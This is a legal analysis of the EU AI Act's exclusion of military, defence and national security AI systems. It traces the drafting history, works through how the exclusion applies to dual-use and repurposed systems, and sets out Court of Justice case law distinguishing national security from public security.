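# National security exclusions in European AI law: which military and intelligence systems fall outside the rules, and why

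## How military and intelligence AI came to be left out of the AI Act

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on AI, entered into force on 1 August 2024. It binds companies that supply AI in the EU, wherever they are based, and the companies and public authorities that use it there. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore covers a police force that buys face recognition software, but not an army that buys targeting software or an intelligence service that buys a program to sort intercepted messages, as long as the software serves no other purpose.

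The exclusion grew as the Act was drafted. In April 2021 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wanted to exclude only military systems. Member state governments then added national security and defence. The European Parliament first kept to the Commission's version but later accepted most of what the governments wanted.

### What the EU has power to regulate

The EU has only the powers that its member states have given it in two treaties, the Treaty on European Union and the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. All other powers stay with the member states. Lawyers call this the principle of conferral. Every EU law must have a legal basis, which is a treaty article that grants the power to make it. The Court of Justice of the European Union (the Court) can annul a law that its legal basis does not support.

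Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU must respect the essential functions of its member states, and national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Governments and the Court of Justice have disagreed for years about how far this clause keeps EU law out of national security matters.

Title V of the same treaty covers defence separately, as part of the common foreign and security policy. *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, explains that this part of the treaty gives the Union civilian and military means for missions outside its territory, such as peace-keeping and joint disarmament operations. The Council, where ministers of the member states meet, makes the decisions in this field and normally needs unanimity. The treaty rules out legislation here and gives the Court almost no jurisdiction.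 Parliament and the Council therefore could not have passed a regulation like the AI Act under these provisions.

The AI Act is based on two articles of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Article 114 lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely in the internal market, and Article 16 lets it protect personal data. The Commission's proposal relied on Article 114 for everything except the limits on police use of live biometric identification in public places, which relied on Article 16. This technology compares the faces or other bodily features of passers-by with a database.

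In legal form, the AI Act is mostly a law about products on a market. A defence ministry that buys software from a company is a customer on the same market as a hospital or a bank, so legislators had to write an exception to keep the ministry's purchases outside the Act.

### What the Act requires, and from when

The Act mainly regulates AI systems, which are machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Most duties fall on providers, which develop AI systems and supply them under their own names. Some fall on deployers, which use AI systems under their own authority. Riskier systems carry heavier duties, and very few duties apply to a system outside the tiers below, such as a spam filter. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own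 systems.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems by sixteen months for one group and a year for the other, because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were running late.

| Tier | Examples | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Scoring people on their social behaviour; live biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions | 2 February 2025 |
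| Prohibitions added in 2026 | Systems that make intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses | Biometric identification, assessment of students, many police tools | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Safety components of lifts or medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots that must disclose that they are machines; marking of AI-generated images and text | 2 August 2026, with four more months to add the marking for systems already on sale |
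| General-purpose models | Documentation for all; safety duties for the most capable | 2 August 2025 |

The exclusion is in the Act's opening chapter, which has applied since 2 February 2025, the same day as the first prohibitions. Those prohibitions have therefore never covered the excluded uses of AI by armed forces and intelligence services. As of December 2026, they are most of what the exclusion exempts these bodies from, since the high-risk duties do not yet bind anyone. The exclusion will matter much more from December 2027, when high-risk systems will need risk management, documentation, human oversight and tested accuracy. The Act will require none of these for a system built only for an intelligence service.

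### The Commission's proposal of 2021

The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. Article 2(3) excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Recital 12, part of the non-binding preamble that explains the law, described a narrower exclusion that applied only where the military use fell under the exclusive remit of the common foreign and security policy.

The recital's wording was awkward. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society group, searched Title V for the phrase "military purposes" and did not find it. The treaty uses phrases such as "military assets", "military means" and "operations having military or defence implications". A national army acting at home under its own government's orders is also not obviously carrying out EU foreign policy, so on a literal reading of the recital, the Act might still have covered its AI systems.

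Neither the article nor the recital mentioned national security, apparently because the Commission thought it unnecessary. The evidence for this is second-hand and comes from the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a table of written comments from seventeen governments on the first part of the proposal. In it, France wrote that the Commission regarded national security as outside the regulation's scope "by nature". France added that several institutions feared the Court would disagree unless the text expressly excluded national security.

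### The governments ask for more

At least nine of the seventeen governments wanted the text to exclude or reserve national security: Belgium, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, France, Latvia, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. Most of them cited the national security clause, reasoning that if national security is the sole responsibility of the member states, the regulation should explicitly leave it to them.

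Sweden gave the fullest legal reason for an explicit exclusion. It cited judgments of October 2020 in which the Court had applied EU privacy law to surveillance measures that governments had defended on national security grounds. Sweden concluded that the treaty clause might not be enough by itself, and that a law had to contain its own exclusion clause. The Commission, by contrast, reportedly saw no need for one because it considered the treaty clause sufficient.

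Czechia argued that, under the Commission's wording, a security agency that wrote its own software would be exempt, but an agency that bought the same software would not, because a system on the market had to comply. It called this unacceptable. It also objected to the word "exclusively", giving the example of an air and space defence system that might one day have to deal with a natural object on a collision course with Earth. It proposed to exclude systems used "predominantly" for national security or defence. Sweden similarly argued that most systems in this field also have civilian uses, and that developers make very few for security alone.

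Denmark wanted the exclusion to apply whether a public or a private body did the work. Estonia wanted it to cover intelligence agencies, but also wanted the text to make clear that the Act would apply to a military system once someone used it for civilian purposes.

Malta and Slovakia were exceptions. Malta thought the regulation should also cover military systems, with exemptions only after a public consultation and a human rights impact assessment. Slovakia doubted whether the legal bases could support the proposal. It mentioned private firms supplying AI systems to security bodies and the military use of civilian systems, and asked the Council's lawyers for an opinion, so that the regulation would not be struck down in court, as earlier EU rules on data retention and data transfers had been.

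### The Council's text, 2021 to 2022

Slovenia chaired the Council in the second half of 2021 and wrote the first compromise. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November, changed the scope to exclude systems developed or used exclusively for military "or national security purposes".

The new recital 12 justified the military and national security exclusions differently. For military systems, the Slovenian drafters argued that public international law was the more appropriate framework, especially for lethal force, and they dropped the Commission's link to the common foreign and security policy. For national security, they relied only on the treaty clause. They also took up Estonia's point, so that a system developed for the military would come under the Act when used for other purposes.

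A progress report from the same month, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), justifies the change in one sentence, which cites the wrong treaty. It refers to Article 4(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lists powers that the EU shares with its member states. The drafters plainly meant Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, and the compromise text a week later cites it correctly. The governments gave their real reasons in their written comments. The progress report does not mention that the Court's 2020 judgments had anything to do with the change.

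Civil society groups objected at once. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, supported by European Digital Rights, Access Now and others, warned that governments could bring back prohibited practices such as live biometric identification by invoking national security. It asked the legislators to replace "military purposes" with the treaty's phrase about operations with military or defence implications. It also opposed a blanket exemption for national security and wanted any exemption to leave other EU law in place. The final article includes none of these changes.

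The Council settled its full negotiating position a year later, on 18 November 2022, under the Czech presidency. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*, a news report from that week, attributed the exemptions for the military, defence and national security to the wishes of a number of member states. Ministers formally adopted the position on 6 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act*.

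### Parliament and the December 2023 compromise

Parliament approved its own version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. Its members rewrote much of the preamble but changed only one word of the Commission's recital 12, which covers military systems, replacing "user" with "deployer" (European Parliament, 2024). The recital excludes military systems within the common foreign and security policy and does not mention national security.

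The two institutions therefore entered negotiations with different exclusions. They reached a deal in December 2023. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) reports that the exclusion was among the last points settled. The outcome was much closer to the Council's position. The final Article 2(3) first preserves the member states' powers over national security. It then excludes AI systems that are sold, supplied for first use or operated "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of entity is involved. Its last paragraph also excludes systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes.

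This text reflects many of the 2021 requests. The Commission's draft was based on the purpose for which a system was developed or used. The final version also covers the purpose for which it is sold, which resolves the Czech complaint about purchased software. The phrase about the type of entity meets Denmark's request, and the words "whether it is a public or private entity" in recital 24 of the Act are nearly the ones Denmark proposed. Czechia wanted "predominantly", but the Act keeps "exclusively" from the Commission's first draft, and much of the exclusion's scope now depends on that word.

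Vogiatzoglou traces the provision to the Council's 2021 draft of the ePrivacy Regulation, on the confidentiality of electronic communications, and says the wording is almost identical. Sweden had asked for a clause on that model. The passage that Czechia quoted from the ePrivacy draft has the same structure, with a reference to matters outside EU law followed by an exclusion that applies regardless of who acts. But it does not contain the word "exclusively", so the AI Act's version is narrower in the respect that matters most for systems with mixed uses.

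The reasons in the preamble changed as well. The Slovenian drafters had justified the military exclusion on the basis of international law. In the final preamble, as it appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24*, the legislators justify excluding military and defence systems by both the national security clause and the special character of defence policy under Title V. The first sentence of that recital also omits the word "exclusively", so it does not quite match the rule.

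The European Parliament approved the final text by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* vote summary.

### The 2026 amendment

The Digital Omnibus gave legislators a chance to revisit the military and national security exclusion in Article 2(3) of the AI Act, but they left it unchanged. They amended other parts of Article 2, replacing paragraphs 2 and 7 and adding paragraph 13, all on product rules and data protection. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the Act, shows no changes to paragraph 3. The amending regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, and its only legal basis is Article 114 TFEU, the internal market power.

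The wording that negotiators agreed in December 2023 is therefore still the law. It raises three questions: which systems it excludes from the Act, whether the treaties required legislators to exclude so much, and which other rules bind armies and intelligence services where the Act does not apply.

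## What the exclusion covers: purpose, exclusivity and who uses the system

The scope of the exclusion depends on the exact wording of Article 2(3) of the AI Act, which has three subparagraphs. The legislators explained in recital 24 how they meant these rules to work, and the Commission has since published its own interpretation.

### The text, subparagraph by subparagraph

Under the article's opening words, the Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law" and does not affect the member states' competences concerning national security, even when a state entrusts the work to a company. This largely repeats the national security clause of the Treaty on European Union. A software company could not tell from this wording whether the Act covers a program it wants to sell, because the wording mentions neither systems nor sales, and only the Court can decide where the scope of Union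 law ends.

The next subparagraph excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as their only purpose is military, defence or national security. This test applies to placing a system on the market, to putting it into service and to using it, and the three terms have separate meanings.

A provider places a system on the market when it first supplies it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays. The means of supply do not matter. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list online access through a programming interface, cloud services, downloads, physical copies and software inside another product. Putting into service means supplying a system to a deployer for its first use, or starting to use a system of one's own. An intelligence service that builds and uses its own system therefore puts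 it into service and is both provider and deployer, so without the exclusion it would have both sets of duties. The Act does not define use, but the Commission takes it to cover any moment after the system has reached the market or gone into service, including when an organisation builds it into a larger system.

The exclusion applies "with or without modification", so it does not matter whether an army adapts a commercial program or uses it as bought.

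The last subparagraph covers systems that nobody has supplied in the EU. It is the counterpart of Article 2(1)(c), which extends the Act to providers and deployers in other countries when their system's output is used in the EU. Suppose an American firm runs image recognition on satellite pictures on its own servers and sends a European defence ministry a list of the vehicles it found. Without this subparagraph, the Act would apply to the firm because the output is used in the EU. The purpose must again be exclusive, but the words "in so far" are missing. If the firm also sent its analyses to a border police force, a strict reader could conclude that it had lost the exclusion for the ministry's work as well. That would be odd, because if the firm sold the software itself in the EU, its military customers' use would remain outside the Act.

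All three subparagraphs leave out general-purpose models, so it is unclear whether the exclusion reaches them.

Neither recital 24 nor the Commission's guidelines are binding, and the Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that only the Court can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines mainly concern the Act's list of prohibited practices and discuss the exclusion in paragraphs 22 to 28. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out that they do not cover the prohibitions that the Digital Omnibus added, but Article 2(3) limits the whole Act, including those prohibitions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it put out for comment in May 2026, add detail on police and intelligence services but are not binding either.

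### Purpose decides, not the type of user

In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission concludes that the exclusion depends on what a system is for, not on who operates it. In its example, an intelligence agency hires a private operator to run live face recognition to gather intelligence. The operator's work is outside the Act, just as the agency's own would be.

The same principle can bring a military body inside the Act. Some member states have gendarmeries, which are police forces with military status. When gendarmes use an AI tool to investigate a burglary, their purpose is law enforcement, so their military status does not exempt that use. In the 2026 draft, the European Commission calls this a functional approach, because it depends on the task that the law gives a body, whatever the body's name. Some intelligence services also investigate or prosecute crimes, and the AI systems they use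 for that work may therefore be high-risk.

The Act does not define any of the three excluded purposes. The Court's definition of national security centres on serious threats to the state and society, such as terrorism. Citing the Court's judgments, the Commission adds that road safety and the administration of justice are not national security. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, object that people apply the term "national security" to very different bodies, from secret services to the intelligence units of ordinary police forces, and see this as a weakness of the exclusion itself.

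"Military" and "defence" have received much less attention. In 2022 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law asked whether the Commission's draft, which mentioned only military purposes, would also exclude peace-keeping, conflict prevention and helping other countries fight terrorism. Legislators later added "defence", which probably makes such missions easier to exclude. Recital 24, however, lists humanitarian purposes among those the Act covers. If soldiers on a peace-keeping mission both guard a checkpoint and distribute food, the recital's wording clearly excludes only the checkpoint software.

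The *Frequently Asked Questions* of the Bundesnetzagentur, the German federal network regulator, loosely describe the exempt systems as those "developed exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes. The final article does not mention development. The Commission's 2021 draft did, but as an alternative to use and only for military purposes. Under the article as adopted, the Act does not cover an army that uses a commercial translation program, but it does cover a police force that takes over an army's surveillance tool. A test based on development alone would reverse both results.

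### "Exclusively": the question for the seller

Under recital 24, if a company sells a system for an excluded purpose and for at least one that is not excluded, such as law enforcement, the system falls under the Act and the company must comply. The Commission calls these dual-use systems and gives the example of a company that offers biometric identification at a distance for both law enforcement and national security.

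Czechia proposed replacing "exclusively" with "predominantly", which would have exempted a company whose customers were mostly armed forces. Under "exclusively", a system supplied to fifty military customers and one police force falls under the Act if the company offers it for police work.

The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. In the general principles chapter of its 2026 draft, the European Commission warns that ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. Limits on use have to be clear, concrete and the same in every document. The Commission wrote this about high-risk classification, but the same evidence should count when a company claims to sell only to armed forces. For example, a brochure showing the software in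 a police control room would weaken that claim, even if the contract restricted the software to military use.

Article 2(3) sets out no procedure for claiming the exclusion. It does not require a company to notify anyone that it is relying on the article, so the company itself first judges whether the exclusion applies. A regulator can challenge that judgement only after learning that the system exists.

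For some products, the word "exclusively" has an effect that legislators may not have wanted. The AI Act bans the sale of certain systems, such as those that infer people's religion or political opinions from their faces or other biometric data. A company may not sell such a system to an employer or a shop, but the Act does not stop it from selling one to an intelligence service, as long as it sells the system only for national security purposes. Data protection law may still prevent the sale.

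Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues on Verfassungsblog that companies selling to both civilian and national security customers will have to develop at least two versions, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. She doubts that the second version would pay for itself, and suspects that the exclusion may be more of a power play than a rule that is used much. Her economic point seems right for ordinary products, but nothing in the Act requires a second version, because an intelligence service can buy the compliant one. A company would build a separate product only if the Act's requirements conflicted with the customer's demands, for instance because the customer wanted a banned function or refused to let the supplier document its data.

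She also sees a difficulty in the timing. A provider must decide what its system is for before selling it, but whether a threat concerns national security or only public security can depend on how serious and immediate it is. A company that sells a tool for detecting extremists' messages cannot know in advance which kind of threat its customer will face.

### "Where and in so far": the question for the user

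The words "where and in so far" allow one product to be both inside and outside the Act. When a provider sells the same system to police and to intelligence services, the European Commission treats it as high-risk in the 2026 draft, but the intelligence services have no duties as deployers. The same applies if police and intelligence services develop a system together and the police will also use it.

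On its own, "exclusively" could mean that any civilian use of a system brings all its users under the Act. An intelligence agency using an ordinary commercial program would then have a deployer's duties. Recital 24 rules out this reading, because it provides that the Act's application to a system should not prevent anyone from using that system for military, defence or national security purposes. The sensible way to reconcile the two is to apply "exclusively" separately to the sale and the use of a system, so that the seller considers every purpose for which it sells the system and the user considers only its own.

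Recital 24 also covers an army that buys a purely civilian product. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, the journalist Raluca Besliu (2026) reports that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's intelligence division, used face recognition from the company Corsight together with Google Photos, a consumer app, to help identify potential targets. If the army of an EU member state did the same, the Act would not cover its use, but the companies would keep whatever duties they already had towards their civilian customers.

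The rules for live face recognition in public places can depend on who uses it. The Act bans its use only for law enforcement, with exceptions, and does not ban its sale, so police and an intelligence service could run the same software on the same cameras. The police would need one of the exceptions, a national law that permits the use and, as a rule, prior authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. The Act would impose no requirements on the intelligence service. This is why the Commission, in its 2025 guidelines, calls a clear boundary particularly important for live recognition and for systems that predict who will commit a crime.

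### Hard cases

The table applies these rules to eight cases. It marks an outcome as probable or unsettled where the article, recital 24 and the Commission's guidelines do not settle it.

| Case | Does the Act apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target | No | Its only purpose is military, both when the maker sells it and when an army uses it |
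| Face recognition that a contractor runs for an intelligence agency | No | The purpose is national security, and it makes no difference that the contractor is a private company |
| The same product, also sold to police | Yes for the seller and the police, no for the agency | The seller offers it for law enforcement too; the agency's own purpose is still an excluded one |
| A military drone system lent for flood relief | Yes, for the relief work | Even temporary civilian or humanitarian use brings a system under the Act, though the duties may be light |
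| Recruitment software in a defence ministry | Yes for a seller with civilian customers; probably yes for the ministry when it hires office staff; unsettled when it selects soldiers | Hiring office staff is an ordinary employer's task, whereas choosing people for combat is closer to defence |
| Europol, the EU's police agency | Yes | It supports national police forces, and the Commission places its activities within the Act |
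| Frontex, the EU's border agency | Yes | It manages borders, which the Act covers as a separate high-risk field |
| A system still in research | No, until someone sells it or puts it into service; tests in real-world conditions can bring it in earlier | The Act has separate exclusions for research, whatever the system is for |

The flood relief system clearly falls under the Act because of recital 24, but it needs the full set of high-risk safeguards only if its purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. In the 2026 draft, the European Commission explains that a system meant only for search and rescue is not high-risk under the heading for border control. A drone that spots people on rooftops might therefore be subject to few obligations. If its software also decided which households rescuers should reach first, it could fall under the heading for ranking emergency responses. If border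 guards also planned to use the drone to find people crossing a frontier, the border-control heading would apply, because the Commission considers every intended use.

The defence ministry's recruitment software is harder to classify, but the Commission's treatment of customs offices suggests that the exclusion does not cover it. The Commission applies the rules on law enforcement to a customs office when it is investigating a crime, but not when it is collecting duties. By analogy, a ministry that ranks applicants for an accounting job is acting as an employer. The ministry could argue that hiring is a defence purpose because an army cannot defend a country without staff. But then almost everything a defence ministry does would be a defence purpose, and the exclusion would depend on who uses the system after all.

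Selecting people for combat is different. The Commission's draft classifies as high-risk a system that tests the eyesight and reactions of candidates for airline pilot jobs. If an air force bought that system to choose fighter pilots, the seller would still have to comply because it also sells to airlines. The air force's duties as a deployer would depend on whether choosing combat pilots is a defence purpose. It probably is, because the weapon's effectiveness depends partly on the pilot's fitness, but neither set of guidelines deals with the question.

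The 2025 guidelines place the activities of Europol and Frontex under the Act in one sentence, without giving a reason. Article 2(3) provides part of the reason. Its reservation about national security protects the competences of member states, and an EU agency cannot claim a competence that the treaty leaves to the states. The rule on systems, by contrast, applies to every type of entity, so an EU military mission abroad could presumably rely on it. Europol cannot, because its job is to support police forces, even though it deals with terrorism, which the Court mentions in defining national security. The Commission's 2026 draft is more precise about Frontex, applying the law enforcement heading only to the extent that the agency does law enforcement work. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' own privacy regulator, supervises AI systems that EU agencies use.

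The Act also excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research (Article 2(6)), and research, testing and development done before a system reaches the market or goes into service (Article 2(8)). A company can therefore work on a targeting tool or a shopping assistant in its laboratory without any duty under the Act, even if it hasn't decided who will buy it.

Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real-world conditions. The Commission gives the example of a town that wants to test face recognition in the streets during carnival by having the system look for volunteers. The town must meet the Act's requirements or use one of its special testing regimes. An army testing a military system on a training ground would not need Article 2(8), because the general exclusion covers systems it uses only for military purposes. Neither exclusion would cover a company testing a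 dual-use system among the public.

### When a military system moves to civilian use

Critics find the exclusion most troubling when a system moves the other way, from an army to a civilian user. Under recital 24, a system developed or used for excluded purposes comes under the Act as soon as anyone uses it for other purposes, even temporarily. Whoever puts it to the new use should make sure that it complies, unless it already does. The Commission adds in its 2025 guidelines that this person must check before the new use begins.

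Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of a system already on the market or in service, so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the heavier duties of a provider. For example, a police force that took over an army's program for recognising suspicious behaviour and used it to profile suspects would have to manage the risks, keep technical documentation and show that the system is accurate. It would have these duties even though the army's supplier built the system and may hold all the records. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could usefully confirm that the article applies to systems the Act did not cover when they were first supplied.

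Constantino and van der Linden expect that a repurposed military system would usually be high-risk and would then need a CE marking, a provider's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. They ask whether anything guarantees that the new user will take this step, and what happens if it does not.

The people Besliu interviewed also point out that nobody assessed the system under the Act while its makers were choosing its data and design. Military developers may train a system on secret data, on data about people who never consented, or on data from operations that give a distorted picture of the population. The Act requires providers of high-risk civilian systems to use relevant, representative and well-documented data. Frank Slijper, who works on the arms trade at the Dutch peace organisation PAX, warns that systems developed under military conditions may fail to meet EU standards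 when they enter civilian use.

Aljosa Ajanovic, a policy adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, thinks an assessment at the point of entry comes too late. He argues that by then regulators cannot fully examine how the developers collected the data, how they trained the model or what they assumed. He also objects to the designs, which he describes as built around surveillance and treating people as potential threats. He says tools for detecting terrorists end up monitoring street protests.

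Justinas Lingevičius, a political scientist at Vilnius University, complains more broadly that the line between civilian and military AI is blurring and that the Act does not explicitly address dual-use systems. He is right that the Act's articles do not use the term, but recital 24 does address such systems and is fairly strict on sellers. He also asks which kinds of military system people may convert, and for which civilian fields. The Act's only guidance on this is its general list of prohibitions and high-risk uses.

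Emanuele Gambula, of the legal research group Lexify, argues that military AI is already subject to some governance, because defence systems have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Slijper is not persuaded, because military systems keep changing and someone would have to keep checking them against civilian requirements.

Gambula has a point about quality. A defence ministry that buys an AI system will normally want proof that it works, and a supplier with test reports and a record of its training data would find a later civilian assessment much easier. But military certification is designed around a military customer's needs. Software that detects intruders at an air base might pass because it almost never misses anyone, even if it raises many false alarms. In a railway station, those false alarms would lead police to stop innocent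 passengers. A military buyer has little reason to test whether they fall more often on one ethnic group, and the Act's data rules exist partly to address such bias. Gambula also mentions shared European frameworks, such as a reference system for defence standards, but he describes them as optional for national authorities, and the one he names deals with technical interoperability.

The law does not go as far as Ajanovic's claim that a late assessment cannot succeed. The new user must still comply when records are missing. If a police force cannot document the training data of a former military system, it cannot show that the system complies, and it cannot lawfully use the system for a high-risk purpose once the high-risk rules apply. It can ask the supplier for the records, retrain the system on new data or buy something else. The burden of military secrecy therefore falls on the person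 who wants to convert the system. Slijper's point about changing systems is harder to answer, because a civilian user must keep its system compliant throughout its life. If the army's supplier keeps sending the same updates to both customers, the police force has to check each significant one.

Civilian use of a military system is hard to detect. If neither the supplier nor the police force discloses a system's origin, the regulator has little evidence, and a loan of a few days may end before anyone hears of it. Besliu found that no single EU institution can track AI systems from EU-funded defence projects after the projects end. However, her article documents no case of a European military AI system entering civilian use without an assessment, so the size of the problem is unknown. One of her main examples, Corsight's software, is instead a commercial product that moved into military use.

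The companies Besliu contacted are at least well placed to move technology between military and civilian use. Indra, a Spanish defence and technology group, offers a product called IndraMind both for defence operations and for modernising civil infrastructure. The German company Hensoldt makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to the electronics of civilian aircraft. Hensoldt told Besliu that neither these computers nor its military sensors had gone into civilian use. She could not establish what internal controls either company has to keep data and tools from military programmes out of civilian products. The Act does not require such controls for the military programme itself.

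The question is partly theoretical until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027. A police force that takes over a military system today must respect the prohibitions and any relevant transparency rules, but needs no conformity assessment. Once those duties begin, a transitional rule in Article 111 will generally exempt systems that were already on the market or in service, unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. It is unsettled whether an army's old system counts as already in service when a civilian user first takes it over. If it does, a private security firm that bought an unaltered military system could argue that the high-risk rules do not apply to it at all. That argument would be hard to reconcile with recital 24, which expects compliance from the moment the purpose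 changes.

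## Where national security ends and public security begins

Most of the hard cases under Article 2(3) depend on what counts as national security, which the AI Act does not define. However, Recital 24 refers to the national security clause of the Treaty on European Union. The Court defined national security under that clause in October 2020 in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case in which French and Belgian associations challenged laws that made telephone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications.

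### The Court's definition

In paragraph 135 of that judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) describes national security as the state's primary interest in protecting its essential functions and the fundamental interests of society. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic constitutional, political, economic or social structures, especially activities that directly threaten society, the population or the state itself, such as terrorism.

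The threshold for a national security threat is high. A gang that robs banks does a lot of harm without destabilising the economy. A small group that plans to seize the parliament building threatens the constitutional structure, even if it never fires a shot.

In paragraph 136, the Court distinguished such threats, by their nature and particular seriousness, from the general risk of tensions and disturbances, even serious ones, which it assigned to public security. In paragraph 137, it added that governments that want companies to keep everyone's data need solid grounds for believing that the threat is genuine and either present or foreseeable.

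The Court returned to the distinction in April 2022, in *G.D. v Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, an Irish case about phone records in a murder prosecution. The Commission argued that governments could treat particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. The CJEU (2022) disagreed, and was concerned that this would create an intermediate category between national and public security. It reasoned that crime is a permanent risk, whereas a threat to national security arises from concrete circumstances and so differs from serious crime in its nature, its seriousness and the specific circumstances that make it up. Vogiatzoglou, on Verfassungsblog, quotes this three-part test as if it came from the 2020 judgment, but the third part dates from 2022.

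Software for tracing drug traffickers or child abusers therefore stays under the AI Act, no matter how serious the crimes are. Software for tracing a cartel that murdered judges and ministers would be harder to classify, because the cartel would be attacking the functions of the state as well as breaking the law.

### How much public security overlaps

EU law defines public security in terms very similar to those for national security. The Court of Justice defined it in *Tsakouridis* (2010), a case about whether Germany could expel a Greek citizen convicted of drug dealing. Recital 19 of the EU's 2018 regulation on the free flow of non-personal data lists nearly the same threats.

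| | National security | Public security |
|---|---|---|
| Interests at stake | Essential functions of the state and fundamental interests of society | Fundamental interests of society, including working institutions and essential public services |
| Danger to people | Direct threats to society or the population | Threats to the survival of the population |
| Foreign and military matters | Not listed separately | Serious disturbance of foreign relations or of peace between nations; risks to military interests |
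| Seriousness | Could seriously destabilise the country's basic structures | Genuine and sufficiently serious |
| Example from the Court | Terrorism | Drug dealing by an organised group |

A cyberattack that shuts down a country's power grid fits under both national security and public security. Military interests are listed only under public security, which few readers would expect.

The definitions overlap partly because they were written for different purposes, and neither was meant to sort software into two legal regimes. In *Tsakouridis* and the 2018 regulation, public security is a reason a government can give for departing from EU rules on free movement, so the concept had to be broad enough to include wars and diplomatic crises. In 2020 the Court needed a category above serious crime that could justify more intrusive surveillance.

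Vogiatzoglou concludes that national security and public security protect much the same interests, but that the threats to them differ in severity and timing. On her reading, a threat to national security is severe, and either present or foreseeable, while a threat to public security is general and permanent. She doubts that anyone can turn this distinction into fixed periods of time.

Timing distinguishes national security from public security even less reliably than she suggests. The French Council of State, which referred part of the 2020 case, described the threats to France's national security as serious and persistent, and the Court of Justice accepted that a government could renew its orders while a threat continued. A threat to national security can therefore last for years, while a threat to public security can be sudden and acute, such as a riot. The main remaining difference is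 severity, which is a matter of degree.

### What the Court has ruled out

Three later judgments deal with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. The GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of Union law, and its preamble gives national security as an example. The Court interprets this exclusion strictly, so it covers only what state authorities do to safeguard national security, or activities in the same category. An activity does not qualify merely because it is typical of a state.

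In *Latvijas Republikas Saeima* (2021), the CJEU considered a Latvian law that required the road safety authority to disclose a driver's penalty points to anyone who could supply the driver's national identification number. The Court held that road safety does not serve to protect the essential functions of the state or the fundamental interests of society. Road accidents kill far more Europeans than terrorism does, so the number of lives at stake evidently does not determine whether an activity counts as national security.

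*Commission v Poland* (2023) concerned a law that made judges declare their memberships of associations, posts in foundations and past membership of political parties. The authorities then published the declarations online. Poland argued that organising the courts was a national matter outside the scope of Union law, and did not plead national security. The CJEU agreed that organising the courts is a national competence but still applied the GDPR, because publishing the declarations was not comparable to an activity intended to safeguard national security. A government therefore cannot avoid the GDPR just by showing that a subject is a national competence.

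The Austrian case came closest to real security work. In April 2018 the lower house of parliament appointed a committee to investigate the BVT, a police authority that protected the constitution and combated terrorism. Members of parliament alleged abuse of authority, politically motivated appointments and the exploitation of investigations into extremist movements. In September the committee questioned a police officer, known in the case as WK, whose unit had searched the BVT's offices and its employees' homes. He worked undercover against street crime and asked for anonymity. The committee published the minutes on the parliament's website with his full name, reasoning that the press had already identified him.

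WK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which rejected the complaint because, as part of the executive, it could not supervise parliament. When the dispute reached the Court, the president of the lower house and the Czech government argued that the GDPR did not apply. They said the committee's work concerned national security because the committee was checking whether the BVT protected national security properly.

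The CJEU rejected this argument in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v WK* (2024). The exclusion depends on the activity, not on who carries it out, so even an authority whose main task is national security must follow the GDPR in its other work. The committee's political scrutiny of the BVT did not appear to be intended to safeguard national security, although the Court left the final check to the Austrian judges. The Court added that the GDPR lets states restrict people's data rights by law where national security requires it, but nothing in the file showed that the committee had claimed a security reason for publishing WK's name.

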